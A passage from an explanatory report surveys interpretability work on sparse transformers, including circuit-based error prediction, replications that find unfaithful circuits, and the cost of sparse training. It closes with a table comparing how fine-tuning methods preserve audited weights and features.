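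Researchers can also use a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. One model averaged a signal for open brackets over the preceding text to determine whether to close a nested list. The researchers worked out that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Such predictions are useful to auditors because they cover inputs that nobody had tested.

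Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. Barez and colleagues reported in November 2026 that keeping such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was still difficult.

The small circuits may also be misleading. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 replication, applied a similar search to a nonsense task: following a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95% accurate, although the model had never learned the task. On a real task, many searches found circuits that failed on a type of sentence the full model usually got right. The replication attributes these problems to the search method and leaves open whether sparse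 training itself is promising.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) remove one weight at a time, have a language model describe where the predictions change, and check the description on new text. They find reliable descriptions for 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a reliable description.

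Limiting the number of active neurons may take fewer resources than limiting the weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each perceptron to be active at once. Descriptions of its neurons predicted with 86.6% accuracy which texts would activate them, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match that loss. Nobody knows yet whether the approach would work as well on a large model trained on varied text.

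Making an existing model sparse would avoid training a new one, but it could invalidate an earlier audit. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that after researchers made GPT-2's attention sparse, only 40% to 50% of the most important attention heads on two tasks were the same as before. Ordinary fine-tuning could also undo weight sparsity, because the zero weights would start to change unless the developer kept resetting them to zero.

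### What each method guarantees

The methods differ in what they keep the same between the audit and the finished model.

| Method | Weights | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing all layers up to the audited one | Identical in those layers | Identical at that layer for the same input |
| Low-rank adapters | Originals identical and recoverable | Can change from the first adapter onwards |
| Distance penalty | Close to the originals | Often similar, with no guarantee |
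| Two-timescale fine-tuning | Inner weights change slowly | Old ones nearly unchanged, proved for an idealised two-layer network |
| Concept ablation | Can change | Can change, but training can't use the deleted direction |
| Updated probes | Originals identical if adapters are used | Can move, but new probes could still read them in the models tested |
| Concept bottleneck | Can change | Match their labels only while training enforces it, and may leak |
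| Sparse training | Can change | Easier to read, but not fixed |

None of these methods guarantees unchanged behaviour, because the readout can still change. The KL penalty in probe-guided fine-tuning constrains the model's predictions directly, but only on the prompts the developer includes. A penalty strong enough to prevent every change would also defeat the purpose of fine-tuning. The developer therefore has to decide which behaviours must stay the same and test those in the finished model.
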